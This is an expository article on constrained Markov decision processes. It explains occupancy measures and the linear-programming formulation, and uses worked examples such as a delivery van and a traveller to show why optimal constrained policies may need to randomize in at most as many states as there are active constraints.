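# Why Optimal Policies under Constraints May Need to Randomize

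## Constrained decision problems and the kinds of policy

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. At each step a decision-maker observes the state of a system, picks an action and collects a reward, and the system moves at random to its next state. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s. Economists, engineers and ecologists use it, as do researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more costs whose expected totals must stay under given limits. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), the standard monograph, treats a single controller with several aims, such as short delays and high throughput. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives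 the examples of self-driving car software that has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort, and a government that wants to slow an epidemic while keeping the economy productive.

A policy is any rule for choosing actions. Without cost limits, some fixed rule that names one action for each state is always as good as any other policy, but under cost limits the best policy may have to choose some actions at random. This follows from the mathematics of the model, which the example of a delivery van can illustrate.

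### The model

A driver makes deliveries one after another. At the start of each leg the van is either on time (T) or late (L), and the driver can drive normally (n) or hurry (h). After a hurried leg the van is always on time. After a normal leg, a van that was on time becomes late with probability 1/3, and a van that was late stays late. Each leg earns a reward of 1 if it begins on time and 0 otherwise. Hurrying uses one extra unit of fuel per leg.

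The general problem has a finite set of states s and a finite set of actions a. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward is r(s,a), and there are K costs c₁(s,a), …, c_K(s,a). A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies the reward and costs at step t by γᵗ, so later ones count for less. For the van, γ = 3/4, which can also be read as a 1/4 chance that the round ends after each leg. The starting distribution μ gives the probability of each state at step 0. The van starts on time with probability 1.

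The constrained problem is to find a policy π that solves

maximize E[ Σ_t γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σ_t γᵗ c_k(sₜ,aₜ) ] ≤ d_k for k = 1, …, K.

The expectation E averages over the starting state, the transitions and any random draws the policy makes. Each inequality is an expected-cost limit, which bounds the average cost over all rounds, as seen from the start, but not the cost in any single round. For the van, K = 1 and d = 0.4, so the discounted number of hurried legs may be at most 0.4 on average. Some authors write the constraints as minimum levels of a utility instead of maximum levels of a cost, which is equivalent after a change of sign.

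### Kinds of policy

A deterministic stationary policy assigns one action to each state, and the driver takes that action whenever the van is in that state. The van example has four such policies, including "hurry whenever late, otherwise drive normally." A randomized stationary policy assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s, and the driver draws a new action from these probabilities every time the van is in that state. This is state-wise randomization. A driver might hurry with probability 2/7 on each late leg.

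A stationary policy depends only on the current state, not on the time or earlier events. A time-dependent policy might allow hurrying only on the first three legs. A history-dependent policy can use the entire past, as in "hurry when late, unless you have hurried twice already". Either of these last two kinds may or may not include random draws.

A mixed policy randomizes only once, at the start. The driver picks one deterministic policy at random before setting out and follows it for the whole round, for example by tossing a coin between "never hurry" and "hurry whenever late". *A property of sequential control processes* (Strauch and Veinott, 1966) showed that for every mixed policy, a single randomized history-dependent policy gives the same probabilities for the entire course of events. In the van example, the driver waits until the van is first late to toss the coin, then repeats the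 resulting decision every later time it is late. Randomized history-dependent policies are therefore the widest class, and the constrained problem takes its maximum over all of them.

Authors differ on whether "stationary" includes policies that use random draws. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) uses "stationary" only for policies without random draws and "randomized stationary" for the rest. Below, "stationary" covers both.

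### Without limits, one action per state is enough

Suppose fuel is free. Let V(s) be the largest expected discounted reward any policy can collect from state s onward. A driver who starts on time and always hurries is never late and earns 1 + 3/4 + (3/4)² + … = 4, so V(T) = 4. A late driver earns nothing on the current leg but can be on time from the next, so V(L) = 3/4 × 4 = 3.

For a driver who is on time and will act as well as possible from the next leg on, hurrying is worth 1 + 3/4 × 4 = 4, and driving normally is worth 1 + 3/4 × (2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 3) = 3.75. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them is worth the average, 3.875, and an average never exceeds the larger value.

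The same comparison works in any finite problem. In state s, action a is worth r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′). A random choice is worth a weighted average of these values, so some single action is at least as good. *The Fundamental Theorem*, a lecture on the theory of reinforcement learning, proves that a policy which takes a best action in every state is optimal overall. Roughly, following that policy for one step and collecting V afterwards is worth V, and repeating the argument shows the same for n steps. The contribution of the final V shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, so in the limit the policy alone is worth V. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Blackwell with the 1965 proof that one deterministic stationary policy is optimal for all starting states at once.

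This reasoning can choose the action in each state separately, because V(s′) summarizes everything that matters about the future. A limit on total fuel links the states, because fuel burned when the driver is on time is no longer available when the driver is late. To solve a constrained problem, we need to describe the whole round at once.

### The occupancy measure

That description is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy uses each pair of state and action:

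x(s,a) = Σ_t γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The quantity x(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times the decision-maker takes action a in state s. For the van under "hurry whenever late", x(T,n) = 3.2, x(L,h) = 0.8, and the other two entries are zero.

Reward and costs are linear in x. The reward at step t equals r(s,a) for whichever pair occurs at that step, so its expectation is Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a). Multiplying by γᵗ, adding over t and changing the order of the sums gives

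expected discounted reward = Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) x(s,a),

and likewise Σ_{s,a} c_k(s,a) x(s,a) for each cost. The change of order is legitimate because rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. For "hurry whenever late" the formulas give a reward of 3.2 and a fuel use of 0.8, twice the limit.

Not every table of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure. The visits to a state consist of the starts there plus the arrivals, and each arrival comes one step after the visit that led to it, so it carries one more factor of γ. For every state s, therefore,

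Σ_a x(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′).

These are the flow equations. Adding them over all states shows that the entries of x always sum to 1/(1−γ), which is 4 for the van. Many authors, including Cevher (2025) in *Linear Programming*, multiply x by 1−γ so that the entries sum to 1 and form a probability distribution. The limits d_k then shrink by the same factor.

Conversely, every nonnegative solution of the flow equations belongs to a policy, which one recovers by division:

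π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σ_b x(s,b).

If the denominator is zero at a state, the policy never reaches that state, so any choice of action probabilities works there. We can check that π has occupancy x by writing y(s) for the denominator and substituting x(s,a) = π(a|s) y(s) into the flow equations. This gives a linear system for y with one equation per state, which has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. The discounted visits under π solve the same system, so they equal y.

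### The linear program

With these pieces the constrained problem becomes a linear program, that is, the maximization of a linear function under linear equations and inequalities:

maximize Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) x(s,a)

subject to

Σ_{s,a} c_k(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ d_k for k = 1, …, K,

Σ_a x(s,a) − γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′) = μ(s) for every state s,

x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

There is one variable for each pair of state and action, one equation for each state and one inequality for each cost limit. The van's program is small enough to solve by hand. The reward is x(T,n) + x(T,h), the fuel limit reads x(T,h) + x(L,h) ≤ 0.4, and the flow equation for the on-time state is

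x(T,n) + x(T,h) = 1 + 3/4 × [ 2/3 x(T,n) + x(T,h) + x(L,h) ].

Solving this for x(T,n) and substituting into the reward gives 2 + 0.5 x(T,h) + 1.5 x(L,h). A unit of fuel adds 1.5 units of reward when the van is late and only 0.5 when it is on time, so the whole allowance should be used on late legs. The optimum has x(L,h) = 0.4, x(T,h) = 0 and x(T,n) = 2.6, and the flow equation for the late state gives x(L,n) = 1. The reward is 2.6. Dividing each x by the total for its state gives the optimal policy, which is to drive normally when on time and to hurry with probability 0.4/1.4 = 2/7 when late.

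The odd fraction shows why x is useful. Hurrying with certainty on late legs uses 0.8 units of fuel. Hurrying with probability 1/2 uses 0.57 units rather than 0.4, because a driver who hurries less often stays late for longer and has more late legs on which to hurry. Expected totals are linear in x but not in the probabilities of a policy, and Cevher lists the resulting non-convexity among the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

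The linear program gives a second, geometric proof that unconstrained problems have deterministic optima. *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a lecture chapter from Polytechnique Montréal, shows that without cost limits the corners of the feasible set correspond to the deterministic stationary policies, and a linear function on such a set always reaches its maximum at some corner. A cost limit cuts through the set and can create new corners that correspond to randomized policies. Such a policy needs to randomize in at most as many states as there are active constraints, meaning those met with equality.

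### What memory adds

The linear program covers only stationary policies, while the original problem also let the driver's choices depend on the time, the history of the round and a coin toss before setting out. This restriction does not reduce the best achievable expected reward, because for every policy allowed in the original problem, some randomized stationary policy has the same occupancy measure, and hence the same expected reward and the same K expected costs.

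The flow equations require only that the next state depend on the current state and action, regardless of how the decision-maker chose the action. The occupancy measure x of a history-dependent policy therefore satisfies them too, and dividing its value for each state and action by the total for that state gives a stationary policy with the same x. An older result, in Derman and Strauch's *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* (1966), matches the policies at each step. It replaces an arbitrary rule with one that, at time t in state s, takes each action with the probability it had under the original rule given that time and state. By induction on t, both rules give every pair of state and action the same probability at every step.

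The coin toss before the round illustrates the theorem. Its occupancy measure is the average of the occupancy measures of the two policies it chooses between, and it equals that of the stationary policy found above.

| Policy | On time, normal | Late, normal | Late, hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hurry | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hurry whenever late | 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Fair coin between these two before the round | 2.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
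| Hurry with probability 2/7 on each late leg | 2.6 | 1 | 0.4 |

The last two policies have equal expected reward and equal expected fuel use, although their individual rounds can look quite different.

*Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) states the equivalence for models whose parameters are known exactly and do not change over time. The equivalence concerns discounted totals, and all rewards and costs must share one discount factor because x is defined with a single γ. For long-run averages, Derman and Strauch report examples with linear constraints in which the optimal rule is not stationary. This cannot happen if, under every deterministic stationary policy, the system has at most one group of states in which it can remain forever.

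The best policy also depends on the starting distribution. If the van begins its round late, the driver who hurries with probability 2/7 on late legs uses 0.8 units of fuel on average, double the limit. Unlike an unconstrained problem, a constrained problem generally has no policy that is best from every start, as Tercan and Ozay (2025) stress in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The linear program therefore has to be solved again when the starting distribution changes.

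## Why every deterministic policy can fall short

In the van example, a driver who may not randomize can keep within the fuel limit of 0.4 only by never hurrying. That earns a reward of 2, while the optimal randomized policy earns 2.6. The same kind of shortfall appears even in problems with a single decision, which have no discounting or changing state, so the arithmetic is easier to follow.

### Three routes and two limits

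In *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Schmalz and Trevizan give the example of a traveller who can go from A to B in three ways. The trip ends at B, and nothing is discounted. The traveller wants to spend as little money as possible while keeping expected fuel and expected time to at most 5 each.

| Choice | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
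| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Slow with probability 0.6, fast with probability 0.4 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5 |

The slow route takes too long and the fast route burns too much fuel, so a traveller who doesn't randomize has to take the medium route and pay 7. The random choice in the last row meets both limits and costs 2.6.

To see that nothing cheaper exists, let a be the probability of the slow route and b that of the medium route, so that the fast route has probability 1 − a − b. The expected totals are

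money = 5 − 4a + 2b,

fuel = 9 − 8a − 4b,

time = 2 + 5a + 2b.

The time limit requires a ≤ 0.6 − 0.4b. Putting the largest allowed a into the first line gives a money cost of 2.6 + 3.6b, which is smallest when b = 0. So the traveller should never take the medium route and should take the slow one with probability 0.6.

At this optimum only the time limit is active, since fuel use is 4.2, which is 0.8 below the limit. The fuel limit therefore doesn't raise the randomizing traveller's bill, but it raises the deterministic traveller's from 5 to 7 by ruling out the fast route. If the medium route were closed, no deterministic choice would meet both limits, but any random choice that takes the slow route with probability between 0.5 and 0.6 would.

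The drawback of this saving is that every trip breaks one of the two limits, and only the averages comply. A slow trip takes 7 units of time, and a fast trip burns 9 units of fuel. Schmalz and Trevizan remark that in many practical applications people would rather take the medium route despite its price. They also note that a deterministic policy doesn't always prevent violations, because its individual runs can also break a limit when actions have random effects.

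Randomizing can be necessary even between policies that are equally good on the main objective. Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, describe a commuter who wants to reach work quickly, with an expected price of at most 15 and an expected effort of at most 10. Running and taking a taxi are equally fast, and the train is slower. Running every day breaks the effort limit, and taking a taxi every day breaks the price limit. The unique optimum is to run or take a taxi, each with probability 1/2, which meets both limits exactly.

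### The polygon of costs and rewards

With one cost, we can plot every policy as a point, with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical. The van's four deterministic policies give three points. "Never hurry" lies at (0, 2), "hurry whenever late" at (0.8, 3.2) and "always hurry" at (4, 4). "Hurry only when on time" also lies at (4, 4), because a driver who follows it from the start is never late. The randomized policies fill the triangle between these three points.

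The same picture holds in every finite discounted problem. Without a cost limit, the corners of the set of occupancy measures are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, and every other occupancy measure is a weighted average of these. A policy's point depends linearly on its occupancy measure, so it is the same weighted average of the deterministic policies' points. The achievable points therefore form a convex polygon. A corner of the polygon cannot be an average of other achievable points, so some deterministic policy must lie there. Other deterministic policies may lie on an edge or in the interior.

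In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove this for any number of discounted objectives, assuming that every state has a positive chance of being the starting state. With two objectives, straight lines between neighbouring corners complete the front, but with three or more, finding the faces takes further work. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) prove the corresponding result for long-run averages, assuming that under every stationary policy the system has just one group of states in which it can remain forever.

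The upper boundary of the polygon gives the best reward R(d) for each limit d. For the van,

R(d) = 2 + 1.5d for 0 ≤ d ≤ 0.8,

R(d) = 3 + 0.25d for 0.8 ≤ d ≤ 4,

R(d) = 4 for d ≥ 4.

The first 0.8 units of fuel go to late legs and yield 1.5 per unit. Any further fuel goes to on-time legs and yields only 0.25 per unit, partly because a driver who hurries when on time has fewer late legs, where hurrying yields more.

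The function R is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, because a fair coin tossed before the round can choose between optimal policies for any two limits. The expected cost is then at most the average of the two limits, and the expected reward is the average of the two best rewards, so the best reward at the average limit must be at least this large. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves concavity for several constraints at once, as a step towards a theorem about Lagrange multipliers.

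If the driver can use only deterministic stationary policies, the best achievable reward rises in steps instead. It is 2 for fuel limits below 0.8, 3.2 for limits from 0.8 up to but not including 4, and 4 for limits of 4 or more. When the limit is just below 0.8, the driver loses almost 1.2 units of reward for lack of a little fuel.

The staircase touches the curve only at its steps, and this also holds in general. Say that a limit binds if lowering it would reduce the best reward or leave no policy that complies. An optimal policy must then use the full allowance, because a policy with a lower expected cost would still comply, and earn the same reward, under a slightly lower limit. Each deterministic stationary policy has one fixed expected cost, and a finite problem has finitely many such policies, so they can be optimal at only finitely many binding limits. For the van these are 0, 0.8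 and 4, and at every other limit between 0 and 4 the driver has to randomize or use memory. This counting argument does not cover deterministic policies with memory, which are far more numerous.

A policy's position along an edge can differ from the probability with which it chooses an action. At d = 0.4, the midpoint of the van's first edge, the driver hurries with probability 2/7 rather than 1/2. Luo and Pappas derive a formula that converts between position and probability for long-run averages.

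In *Delay-Optimal Buffer-Aware Scheduling with Adaptive Transmission*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2016) draw the polygon for a radio transmitter that stores data packets in a buffer. Sending more packets at once shortens the delay but uses more power per packet. One, two and three packets take 1, 4 and 9 units of power. For a buffer of six packets, they plot the average power and delay of every deterministic policy, and the achievable region is the convex polygon around these points. The corners on the best tradeoff curve are threshold policies, which send more packets as the queue grows. To reach points on the curve between two corners, the transmitter randomizes how many packets it sends at one queue length.

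Replacing the fuel limit with a price per unit of fuel does not remove the need to randomize. For the van, "always hurry" is best at a price below 0.25, "hurry whenever late" is best between 0.25 and 1.5, and "never hurry" is best above 1.5. None of these policies uses 0.4 units. At a price of exactly 1.5, all policies on the first edge tie, including those that use too much fuel, so the driver cannot choose among them by price alone. Luo and Pappas study a problem in which a sensor sends measurements of a two-link robot over an unreliable channel. They report that when 30 percent of transmissions succeed, the same deterministic policy is best at every price per transmission from 108.7 to 178.1.

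Randomizing can also be worthwhile without a hard limit. In the same sensor problem, Luo and Pappas replace the constant price with a penalty that rises steeply once the average transmission rate nears 0.6, and the best policy again lies on an edge between two deterministic ones. A constant price keeps the objective linear in the occupancy measure, so some corner is always optimal, but a curved penalty on an average removes that guarantee.

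### A two-state example

An example in Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows how much reward can be lost by using only deterministic policies. It has two states, left and right. On the left, the decision-maker can stay or move right. On the right, staying is the only action. Moving right and staying on the right each earn a reward of 1, and staying on the left earns 0. A second quantity has the same values, except that moving right counts as −1, and its expected total must be at least 0. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step matters.

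Let β be the probability of starting on the left and p the probability of staying there. Then

expected reward = β(1 − p) + (1 − β) = 1 − βp,

second quantity = −β(1 − p) + (1 − β) = 1 − 2β + βp.

If β is at most 1/2, moving right with certainty satisfies the constraint. If β is greater than 1/2, the constraint requires p ≥ (2β − 1)/β. The reward falls as p rises, so the unique optimum is

p* = (2β − 1)/β,

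with a reward of 2(1 − β). For β = 3/4, the decision-maker stays with probability 2/3 and earns 1/2.

For β strictly between 1/2 and 1, the only deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint is always to stay. It earns 1 − β, which is half the optimum, and no policy earns less. As β falls towards 1/2, the optimal reward approaches 1, the most any policy could earn without the constraint, while the reward for always staying approaches 1/2. The loss from requiring a deterministic policy can therefore be arbitrarily close to the whole gap between the best and worst policies. Memory does not help, because everything depends on the first action.

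The loss remains when later steps also count. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) reworks the example with a discount factor of 1/4. With a 7/9 chance of starting on the left, the unique optimal stationary policy stays with probability 1/2. Substituting this into the value formulas gives a reward of 8/9, against 8/27 for always staying, which is again the only deterministic stationary policy that satisfies the constraint. A decision-maker with memory can now recover part of the difference by staying for one step and then moving right, which satisfies the constraint and earns 5/9.

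The formula for p* also shows how strongly the optimum can depend on the starting distribution. A decision-maker on the left should stay with probability 1/3 if β = 0.6 and with probability 8/9 if β = 0.9, even though the state, the actions and their consequences are the same. Starts on the right add to the second quantity, and this surplus offsets moves from the left. When starts on the right are rarer, the surplus is smaller and can offset fewer moves.

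The best reward is easier to transfer from one starting distribution to another than the policy is. Tercan and Ozay show that the Lagrange multipliers and corresponding state values from one solved problem give an upper bound on the best reward from any other starting distribution. In the two-state example with β = 3/4, the multiplier is 1. Adding the second quantity to the reward with weight 1 makes both actions on the left worth 0 and a start on the right worth 2. The bound is therefore 2(1 − β), which is exact for every β from 1/2 to 1, although each β requires a different p to attain it.

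### Coin flips in statistical tests

Statisticians faced the same problem in hypothesis testing. A test is a rule for deciding from data whether to reject a hypothesis. The statistician limits the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true, often to 5 percent. Among the tests that meet this limit, the statistician seeks the one with the greatest power, which is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when a stated alternative is true.

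Suppose the statistician tosses a coin five times to test whether it is fair, against the alternative that it lands heads with probability 0.8. If the coin is fair, the 32 possible sequences are equally likely. Rejecting on two of them would give an error rate of 6.25 percent, above the 5 percent limit, so a deterministic test can reject on only one. The best choice is five heads, which gives an error rate of 3.1 percent and a power of 33 percent. A statistician who also rejects with probability 0.12 after four heads raises the error rate to exactly 5 percent and the power to 38 percent. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test within the 5 percent limit has greater power.

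A test's error rate corresponds to a policy's expected cost, and its power to the expected reward. Both are linear in the probabilities of rejecting, so the error rates and powers of all possible tests form a convex polygon with deterministic tests at its corners. A 5 percent limit on the error rate falls between two corners. Egon Pearson, who helped develop the theory, expected little resistance to randomized tests, but few statisticians use them today.

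## The theorem: no more randomized states than active constraints

In every finite discounted problem that has a solution, some optimal policy randomizes in no more states than there are active constraints. For example, the van driver has one fuel limit and randomizes in one state. The traveller has two limits, but only the time limit is active, and he randomizes between two routes at one point. The proof works by counting the variables and equations of the linear program.

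### The statement

Take a finite discounted CMDP with a fixed starting distribution and K expected-cost limits, and suppose that at least one policy meets all the limits. Say that a policy reaches a state if its expected discounted number of visits there is positive, and that it uses the pair (s,a) if π(a|s) > 0. Then some stationary policy is optimal among all policies, including those with memory, and satisfies

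(pairs it uses in reached states) ≤ (reached states) + m,

where m is the number of constraints that are active under this policy.

Every reached state needs at least one action, so at most m actions are left over. Each state where the policy randomizes uses at least one of these extra actions, so the policy randomizes in at most m reached states, and m is never larger than K.

The usual name for such policies, "M-randomized", comes from *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996). For finite problems, Denardo and colleagues call a stationary policy M-randomized if it uses at most |S| + M state-action pairs, where |S| is the number of states. A deterministic policy uses exactly |S| pairs, so it is 0-randomized. A 2-randomized policy might randomize between two actions in each of two states, or among three actions in a single state.

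### The proof

Begin by turning each cost limit into an equation. Let u_k ≥ 0 be the slack of limit k, meaning the part of the allowance that the policy leaves unused:

Σ_{s,a} c_k(s,a) x(s,a) + u_k = d_k.

Constraint k is active exactly when u_k = 0. The program now has |S| + K equations, including the flow equations, and its variables are the entries of x and the K slacks. For the van, this makes three equations in five variables.

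The feasible set is nonempty and closed, and it is bounded because the entries of x always sum to 1/(1−γ), so an optimal solution exists. There may be many, so we choose one with the fewest positive variables, counting slacks. This solution is a vertex of the feasible set.

Each variable has a column, which is the list of its coefficients in the |S| + K equations. The columns of the positive variables in the chosen solution are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero unless all the weights are zero. Suppose some weights h, not all zero, made the weighted sum zero. Adding or subtracting a small multiple of h would then leave every equation true and keep the positive variables positive. Neither change could raise the reward, because the solution is optimal, so the reward, being linear, would be constant along the whole line. Because the feasible set is bounded, moving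 along the line would eventually bring a positive variable to zero. The solution where this first happens would still be optimal but have fewer positive variables, which contradicts the choice of solution.

Columns with |S| + K entries can be linearly independent only if there are at most |S| + K of them. So at most |S| + K variables are positive. Let n be the number of positive entries of x. Each of the K − m inactive constraints has a positive slack, which leaves

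n + (K − m) ≤ |S| + K, and hence n ≤ |S| + m.

If the policy reaches every state, this is the theorem.

States that the policy never reaches need more care, because each adds an equation to the count but no positive variable. Suppose the van's fuel limit is 5. The best policy is then to hurry on every leg, the van is never late, and the limit is inactive. The inequality just derived allows two positive entries of x, so it does not rule out randomizing in the on-time state, even though no constraint is active.

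The flow equation of an unreached state s removes this gap. Its left side is zero, so it reads

0 = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′).

No term on the right is negative, so all of them are zero. Every pair (s′,a′) with a positive x(s′,a′) must therefore have γP(s|s′,a′) = 0, which means that its column has a zero in the row for s. If the policy reaches R states, the columns of the positive variables have at most R + K entries that are not zero in all of them. The count becomes

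n + (K − m) ≤ R + K, and hence n ≤ R + m.

For the van with a limit of 5, this gives n ≤ 1, as it should.

The last step is to recover the policy from x. In every reached state s, the policy takes action a with probability π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σ_b x(s,b). In the other states it can take any single action. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) uses the same method for long-run averages, with a rule fixed in advance for states of zero occupancy. The policy uses at most R + m state-action pairs in reached states and |S| − R in the others, so it is m-randomized. It has occupancy measure x, and no policy with memory can do better than the best stationary one, so it is optimal among all policies.

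When there are no constraints, m is zero and the policy takes one action in each state. The familiar result about unconstrained problems is thus a special case of the theorem.

### The count in the earlier examples

The examples from the previous sections all obey the bound, though not all of them use it up.

| Problem | Reached states | Active limits | Pairs used in reached states | Randomized states |
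|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van, fuel limit 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Van, fuel limit 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Van, fuel limit 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Traveller with three routes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Commuter who runs or takes a taxi | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the traveller example, counting only active constraints gives a tighter bound than counting all K. With two limits, a count of K alone would allow a random choice among all three routes. But the fuel limit has a slack of 0.8, which is one of the three positive variables, and the other two correspond to routes.

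An active limit counts even if it does not reduce the reward. Removing both of the commuter's limits would not shorten the trip, so the Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the optimum would improve if a limit were loosened slightly, can both be zero. The commuter still has to randomize, so m cannot be replaced by the number of limits with a positive multiplier.

### When the bound is exact

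No smaller bound can hold in general. Consider K states and a discount factor of 0, so only the first action matters. The process starts in each state with probability 1/K. In every state, a safe action earns 0 and a risky action earns 1. Each state k has its own constraint, which caps the probability of starting in k and taking the risky action at 1/(2K).

Let p_k be the probability of the risky action in state k. The limits and the reward are

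p_k / K ≤ 1/(2K) for k = 1, …, K,

expected reward = (p₁ + … + p_K) / K.

Each limit requires p_k ≤ 1/2, and the reward rises with every p_k, so the unique optimal policy sets p_k = 1/2 for every k and earns a reward of 1/2. This policy randomizes in all K states, and all K constraints are active. The only deterministic policy that meets the limits takes the safe action everywhere and earns zero reward. Memory cannot help because there is no history to use when choosing the first action.

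The extra actions can also all be in one state. Suppose a single state has K + 1 actions. One action earns 0 and the other K earn 1 each, but a separate constraint limits each rewarding action's probability to 1/(K+1). The optimal policy takes all K + 1 actions with equal probability, so it uses K extra actions, the most the theorem allows, in one randomized state. The bound on extra actions is therefore more informative than the bound on states that follows from it.

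### When fewer states are enough

If every limit in the example with K one-step states is raised from 1/(2K) to exactly 1/K, the decision-maker can take the risky action with certainty in every state. All K constraints are still active, but the optimum is deterministic. The same is true of the van with a fuel limit of 0.8, because "hurry whenever late" uses exactly the whole allowance. In linear programming, these solutions are degenerate, meaning that they have fewer positive variables than independent equations.

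An active constraint can also be redundant. Suppose we keep the K limits at 1/(2K) and add one that caps the overall probability of the risky action at 1/2. The new limit is active at the optimum, so there are K + 1 active constraints. But it is the sum of the other K limits, so the policy still randomizes in K states.

If the cost coefficients of one active constraint are a weighted sum of those of the other active constraints and the flow equations, its row does not increase the number of columns that can be linearly independent. The proof therefore still works if m counts only the active constraints left after removing such redundant ones. For example, suppose a driver must keep the discounted number of hurried legs at or below 0.4 and the discounted number of normal legs at or above 3.6. Both limits are active, but they count as one because the two numbers always add up to 4.

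Overlaps of this kind occur in practice. Sun and Pappas (2026), in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, study a scheduler that decides which of K sensors may transmit in each time slot. Each sensor has a limit on how often it transmits, and another limit applies to the overall transmission frequency. Since at most one sensor transmits per slot, the overall frequency is the sum of the sensors' individual frequencies, so the K + 1 limits count as at most K constraints.

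Their numerical example has two sensors, with limits of 0.35 and 0.30, and an overall limit of 0.5. The separate limits add up to 0.65, more than the overall limit, so they cannot both be active. If the first sensor's limit is lowered to 0.2, all three limits can be active at once, but whenever any two are active, the third is too.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that one sparingly randomized optimum exists. Other optimal policies may randomize much more. Take two one-step states, each with a starting probability of 1/2, and replace their separate limits by a single limit of 0.3 on the overall probability of the risky action. Every policy with

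p₁ + p₂ = 0.6

is optimal and earns 0.3. The two corners of this set of solutions are (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), and each randomizes in one state, as the theorem predicts. The policy (0.3, 0.3) earns just as much and randomizes in both. With a hundred such states and one shared limit, an optimal policy could randomize in all hundred.

The resulting policy depends on the software. The simplex method moves from vertex to vertex and returns a vertex. Interior-point methods approach the set of optimal solutions from inside the feasible set, and in this example they converge to (0.3, 0.3) unless a further step moves the result to a corner. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* constructs a policy from whatever solution the linear program has, which is enough for optimality but does not by itself limit the randomization. To get few randomized states, one can use the proof's argument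 as a procedure, repeatedly finding a direction that keeps all the equations true and following it until a variable reaches zero. Starting from (0.3, 0.3), a single move leads to a corner. If the program has only one optimal solution, that solution is already a vertex, so the procedure is unnecessary.

A policy that randomizes in few states can still make many random draws. The van driver randomizes only when late, but makes a new draw on every late leg. If the round ends with probability 1/4 after each leg, the driver makes 1.4 draws per round on average. If the process never ends and the discount factor only gives later legs less weight, the driver makes infinitely many draws.

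In a second theorem, Feinberg and Shwartz prove that with M constraints there is also an optimal policy that eventually becomes deterministic and stationary. Before that point the policy may depend on time, but randomization adds at most M actions in total across all combinations of time and state, and the dependence on time also adds at most M. They point out that the number of constraints then limits the randomization along every possible course of events.

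The van has a simple policy of this kind. The driver always drives normally when on time. When late on the second or third leg, the driver hurries. When late on the fourth leg, the driver hurries with probability 8/35. From the fifth leg on, the driver never hurries again. To check the fuel use, note that a driver who hurries on every late leg until then is late on the second leg with probability 1/3, on the third with probability 2/9 and on the fourth with probability 7/27. The discounted fuel use is therefore

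3/4 × 1/3 + 9/16 × 2/9 + 27/64 × 7/27 × 8/35 = 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.4.

All the fuel goes to late legs, so the reward is 2 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 2.6, the same as for the stationary optimum. This driver makes at most one random draw per round. If rounds end with probability 1/4 after each leg, the draw occurs in 7/64 of them, or about one round in nine. But the driver has to keep track of which leg it is.

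The theorem applies to only one starting distribution at a time. If the van starts its round late, the optimal policy still randomizes in one state at a fuel limit of 0.4, but the flow equations now give x(L,h) = 0.4 and x(L,n) = 3, so the driver should hurry on late legs with probability 2/17 instead of 2/7. If a single policy had to respect the limit from both starts, each start would have its own occupancy measure, and the count for one linear program would no longer apply.

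### From Ross to Altman

*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Ross, 1989) proves the theorem for long-run average costs. It assumes that the state and action sets are finite and that the model is unichain, meaning that under every deterministic stationary policy the system has exactly one recurrent class, a group of states in which it eventually remains. With K constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most K actions beyond one per state, so it randomizes in at most K states. Such a policy can be found by solving a linear program. For a single constraint, the paper also gives a deterministic alternative that changes over time in a round-robin fashion.

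The counting works almost as in the discounted case. Here x(s,a) is the long-run fraction of time that the system spends in state s while the policy takes action a, and the flow equations become

Σ_a x(s,a) = Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′) for every state s.

Adding all the equations gives the same total on both sides, so one of them follows from the rest. The requirement that the fractions sum to 1 replaces it, so there are again |S| independent equations besides the K cost limits.

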